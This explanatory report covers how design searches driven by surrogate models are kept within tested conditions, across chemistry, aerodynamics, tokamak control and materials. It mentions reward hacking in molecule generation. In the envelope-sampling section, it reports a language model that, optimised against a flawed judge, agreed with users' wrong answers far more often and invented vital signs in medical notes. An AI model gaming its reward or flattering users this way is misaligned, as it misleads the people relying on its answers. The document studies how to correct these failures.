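*Impact of Applicability Domains to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Langevin, Grebner and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 rules for limiting a neural network that generates molecules as strings of characters. A random forest scored each molecule by its predicted activity against a protein, and any molecule outside the chosen domain scored zero. The network then trained on its highest-scoring molecules and repeated the cycle 150 times.

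Most of the rules failed on the main public dataset of 667 molecules tested against the protein JAK2. One rule accepted any molecule with an atom-pair similarity above 0.5 to at least one known molecule. The generator met this rule with molecules that were on average about twice as heavy as the known ones and contained far more sulphur.

Three stricter rules worked, and each combined two checks. The first check kept general properties, such as weight, charge and number of rings, within the ranges of the known molecules. The second in effect banned any small group of atoms not found in those molecules. The best of the three rules also counted how often each group occurred, because a long chain can consist entirely of familiar groups.

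The researchers repeated the JAK2 trial with two genetic algorithms, which alter and recombine existing molecules. These also produced reasonable molecules under looser rules, whereas the neural network, which is more flexible, needed tighter limits. Under the same strict rule, the neural network reached far higher predicted activity than either genetic algorithm, but the genetic algorithms generally rediscovered more of the active molecules that the researchers had hidden.

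A rule that suits one dataset may not suit another. On a set that mixed two chemical families, even the best rule gave molecules with little variety and poor scores for drug-likeness. Langevin and colleagues judged the rules by whether the molecules resembled ones that chemists would consider making. The trial is good evidence that a strict domain can stop a generator from producing absurd molecules, but nobody measured the molecules' activity, so it provides little evidence about whether the activity predictions inside the domain were correct.

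### Balancing several domains at once

A drug has to be absorbed and survive in the body as well as act on its target, so designers use several predictors with different training data. If they require high similarity to every training set, there may be no molecule that qualifies. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, built a program called DyRAMO that looks for a workable compromise by repeating three steps:

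1. Set a reliability level for each predictor. A level of 0.6 means that a molecule must have a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.6 to some molecule in that predictor's training data.
2. Run a molecule generator. A molecule inside all the domains earns a weighted geometric mean of its predicted properties, each scaled from 0 to 1. A molecule outside any domain earns zero.
3. Score the whole run by multiplying the geometric mean of the rescaled reliability levels by the average reward of the best 10 per cent of molecules.

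If the rescaled levels are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and the best molecules score 0.7 on average, the run scores (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4)^(1/3) × 0.7, or about 0.40. A run with every level at 0.9 would score zero if no molecule qualified, and a run with every level at 0.2 could never score more than 0.2. An optimiser uses the scores of earlier runs to choose the next set of levels. Three properties give 512,000 possible combinations of levels, and each search tried 40.

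The test was to design molecules that block EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, stay stable in the body and pass through cell membranes. DyRAMO set the levels at 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. Its molecules had high predicted activity and shared a core structure with known EGFR drugs. When the researchers ran the generator without any domains, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules did not resemble known EGFR drugs at all.

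DyRAMO also produced gefitinib, an approved drug that the researchers had removed from the predictors' training data. This is encouraging, but the generator was trained on 224,153 molecules from a public database, which may have included gefitinib or close relatives. The team does not report synthesizing or measuring any new molecule.

The chosen levels are also compromises, not measured error rates. At 0.43, the most similar training molecule may share fewer than half of its features with the new one. In a harder test with 13 properties, the program could choose only among levels of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and most of the levels it chose were low. Yoshizawa and colleagues also warn that a small change in structure sometimes greatly alters a molecule's activity, which a similarity rule cannot detect.

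### Checking only the conditions a design meets

*Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies its validity rule only at the speeds and angles where a glider design flies. Requiring accurate predictions at every possible speed and angle would be wasteful, because a given wing will meet only some of them. This method applies the earlier argument about local conditions to a design search.

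Researchers designed the wing of a 65-gram glider together with the commands that steer it. The equations of motion stay exact, and a surrogate model called NeuralFoil supplies only the wing's lift, drag and turning moment. NeuralFoil was trained on results from XFoil, a standard program for calculating the flow around wing sections. NeuralFoil also returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 that falls as a case moves away from its training data.

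After each change to the wing, the program works out the best flight path for the new shape. It then looks up the surrogate's confidence c on a grid of angles and Reynolds numbers and requires

c(ψ, sᵢ) ≥ 0.6 for every grid point sᵢ within 0.1 of the flight path,

where ψ is the wing shape and the distance is in rescaled units. When the shape changes, the flight path changes, and so do the points that the program checks.

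The researchers ran the short-landing task with and without this rule. A lower cost means a better landing.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 160 | 192 |
| Surrogate's confidence | Near 0 | 0.97 |
| Median error against XFoil | 13%, where XFoil gave an answer | 3.5% |

Without the rule, XFoil failed to reach a solution at 92 per cent of the conditions near the flight path. The wing's upper surface had crossed its lower surface, so the shape with the predicted 17 per cent advantage could not be built.

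With the rule in place, the search still raised the average distance in the gliding task from 24 metres for the initial wings to 60 metres, according to XFoil. But Affinita and colleagues compared their rule only with having no rule, so they do not show how many good wings a stricter rule would have lost. They also did not fly any of the wings, and XFoil may be wrong, particularly when a wing stalls.

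### A plasma controller that avoided the simulator's weak spots

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network entirely in a physics-based simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland.

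The researchers knew that the simulator represented some conditions poorly. If the plasma entered one of these conditions during training, the program could stop the run and impose a large penalty, so the network learned to avoid them. The researchers call this "learned-region avoidance". They used the same method for a hardware fault in which a coil's power supply could get stuck at zero when its current changed direction. They penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to apply more voltage and cross zero quickly.

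They then ran the network on the real machine without adjusting it. In the first full test, the typical error in the plasma's current was 0.62 kiloamperes, and its boundary was typically 0.75 centimetres from the target. They had aimed for an accuracy of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Their method of locating the boundary is accurate only to about a centimetre.

Avoidance still allowed a new configuration. In another experiment, the controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. The researchers describe this configuration as previously unknown for such control.

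It is unclear from the runs how much of this success came from avoidance, because Degrave and colleagues also modelled sensor noise and delays, and varied uncertain plasma properties during training within ranges taken from experiments. Avoidance also depends on knowing where the simulator fails, so the firm that overlooked buckling could not have penalised it.

Several teams have since developed the approach. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, improved the controller's accuracy, shortened its training and confirmed their simulated results in new experiments on TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to an American tokamak, using a different simulator, and *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical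 tokamak* (2026) applies it to a third machine. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, worked with models learned from data and studied how to shut a plasma down.

### Where to spend a few true measurements

Measurements add to the tested cases, but a team can usually make only a few. Measuring typical designs tends to miss rare errors. A common alternative is to optimise first, measure the resulting designs, correct the model and repeat.

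Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a third choice, which they call envelope sampling. They first optimise a language model against the flawed judge. They then ask, for each possible output, how likely it could become if the judge's score were wrong by some plausible amount. If the optimised model gives an output with probability p, its sampling weight is

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λσ)),

where λ is the optimisation pressure and σ is the largest plausible error in the score of that output. With λ = 4 and σ = 3, an output with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of 0.14. Two answers with probabilities of 38 and 62 per cent both get weights very close to 1, so the method samples them about equally often. It therefore collects labels for outputs that are still rare but might take over after a correction.

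In one experiment, a language model answered 3.1 per cent of factual questions wrongly after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Optimising the model against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7 per cent. The researchers then repeated the optimisation after correcting the judge with a limited number of labelled answers.

| Where the labelled answers came from | Error with 64 labels | Error with 256 labels |
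|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.4% | 33.5% |
| Optimised model | 22.7% | 4.8% |
| Envelope sampling | 20.3% | 2.1% |

Most of the benefit came from labelling what the optimised model produced, and the envelope added a little more. In a second experiment, on writing medical notes, the envelope added nothing measurable. With eight labelled notes in each of three runs, 29 of 192 final notes contained at least three invented vital signs when the original model had written the labelled notes. The count was 1 when the optimised model had written them and 4 with envelope sampling. Another language model, not a physician, labelled the notes.

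The envelope did much better in a simulation where the judge overrated four kinds of bad output by different amounts. The optimised model concentrated on the most overrated kind, so labelling its outputs corrected the judge's error on that kind but not on the other three. Further rounds of retraining could uncover such errors one at a time, as repeated patching did in the solar-panel search, but each round needs new measurements and another search.

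Nobody appears to have tried envelope sampling on a physical simulator. It requires the probability that the designer would produce each design, which a language model can supply but many engineering search programs cannot. It also assumes a limit on the judge's error, which the researchers say people typically cannot verify. An engineer could borrow the main idea by measuring a few high-scoring designs of different types instead of only the top-scoring one.

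### Searching outside the data on purpose

In *GUIDe*, Mu, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for designs whose behaviour was not in their training data. They worked on a material modelled on mother-of-pearl, in which thin, soft layers join hard grains. Ten numbers describe how the layers stretch and fail. They aimed to match a chosen stress-strain curve.

GUIDe uses a surrogate trained on 1,669 runs of a finite-element simulator, which divides the material into small pieces and calculates the forces between them. The surrogate predicts a design's whole curve and the uncertainty of that prediction. GUIDe uses both to calculate the probability that the curve stays within the permitted distance of the target, then samples designs in proportion to that probability. A search for the single best match would be more likely to pick a design that looks better than it is because of a prediction error.

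For 50 ordinary targets, 63.9 per cent of GUIDe's designs met the target in the finite-element simulator, compared with 16 per cent for a genetic algorithm using the same kind of surrogate. The researchers then set four targets outside the range of the training data, including a material 50 per cent stiffer than the stiffest training example. GUIDe found successful designs for all four, but for the last, a strong material that deforms before it snaps, only 10 per cent of the 200 simulated designs succeeded. The researchers had chosen those 200 to be as varied as possible, which may have lowered the rate.

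For the third target, the genetic algorithm's best designs had predicted curves close to the target, but none met it in the simulator. GUIDe also returned no designs when the researchers requested a parabola or random noise as the stress curve. Its uncertainty estimate was therefore useful beyond the data, though far from a guarantee.

Mu and colleagues confirmed their designs only with the same kind of finite-element simulation that had produced the training data, and made no physical samples. Some of the stiff designs reached strengths up to 1,230 megapascals, about 3.5 times that of the strongest training example. The simulator assumes that the grains do not break, which may not hold at such stresses. Someone would also have to find a real material for the layers with the ten required values.

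### Reject the design or test it?

Engineers may object that constraints exclude the designs worth finding. That is a reasonable objection to the rule for metal surfaces that rejected every training example with a very high work function. The objection is weak in the glider trial, because the design that the rule excluded was impossible.

The usual recommendation is to test flagged designs instead of rejecting them. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest physics-based simulation for molecules with low reliability, and *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* recommends checks with independent methods and retraining on experimentally verified data. But if a search gives every design outside the tested conditions a score of zero, engineers will probably never see one to test. To see what it may be missing, a team can run the search with and without the constraint and compare the predicted scores.

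If a design has a probability p of working and would be worth V if it did, a test is worth buying when it costs less than pV. At a 10 per cent chance, a $5,000 test is worth buying if the design would be worth more than $50,000. For a $425,000 nuclear critical experiment, the threshold is $4.25 million. This calculation somewhat undervalues testing because it leaves out what engineers could learn from a test about later designs. It also requires an estimate of p, which is hard to make outside the tested cases.

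If a rule flags most new designs, as the nearest-neighbour rule did in some of the trials by Hosni and colleagues, a team can't test them all. It then needs cheaper checks to decide which ones to test physically.

### One flagged bracket from start to finish

Suppose the bracket firm's search proposes a hollow arm for a load of 1,200 newtons. The arm is a rectangular aluminium tube 200 mm long, 20 mm wide and 10 mm deep, with walls 1 mm thick. A solid arm of the same length and width must be about 4.4 mm thick to carry twice the load without buckling. The tube uses 36 per cent less metal, so the design is worth some effort.

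The range check flags the new design at once, because the firm has tested only solid arms between 2 and 6 mm thick. An engineer then works out which local conditions are new. The load enters through a pin 6 mm across, as in the earlier tests.

| Local condition | Highest value tested | Hollow arm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress along the arm | 25 MPa | 21 MPa | Inside |
| Load divided by buckling load | 0.65 | 0.08 | Inside |
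| Pressure of the pin on the hole | 83 MPa | 100 MPa | Outside |
| Width of a wall divided by its thickness | 10 | 20 | Outside |

The arm as a whole is less likely to buckle than the arms the firm has tested. The remaining concerns are that a thin wall might wrinkle and that the pin might crush the metal around its hole, neither of which the firm's simulator calculates.

The engineer therefore uses a second simulator that includes both effects, and first runs it on several brackets that the firm has already broken. Suppose it predicts their failure loads to within 10 per cent. It then predicts that the hollow arm will not wrinkle at any load the metal could carry, but that the wall will fold beside the pin at 2,100 newtons. The firm requires 2,400 newtons, twice the working load, so the arm would fall short even if the prediction were 10 per cent too low.

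A physical test of this version would probably confirm a fault the firm can easily fix. The engineer adds a 1 mm plate around each hole, which halves the pin pressure to 50 megapascals and brings it back into the tested range. The second simulator now predicts failure at 4,000 newtons.

The firm decides that all three of the revised arms must hold 2,400 newtons, then makes and tests them. They fail at 3,300, 3,450 and 3,600 newtons. The design passes, although the simulator overestimated the weakest arm's strength by 21 per cent, twice its error on the solid brackets. The engineer records that error and the test conditions. She can use the error for the next hollow arm if its walls are about as thick and it stays at room temperature, but an arm with 0.5 mm walls would need another test.
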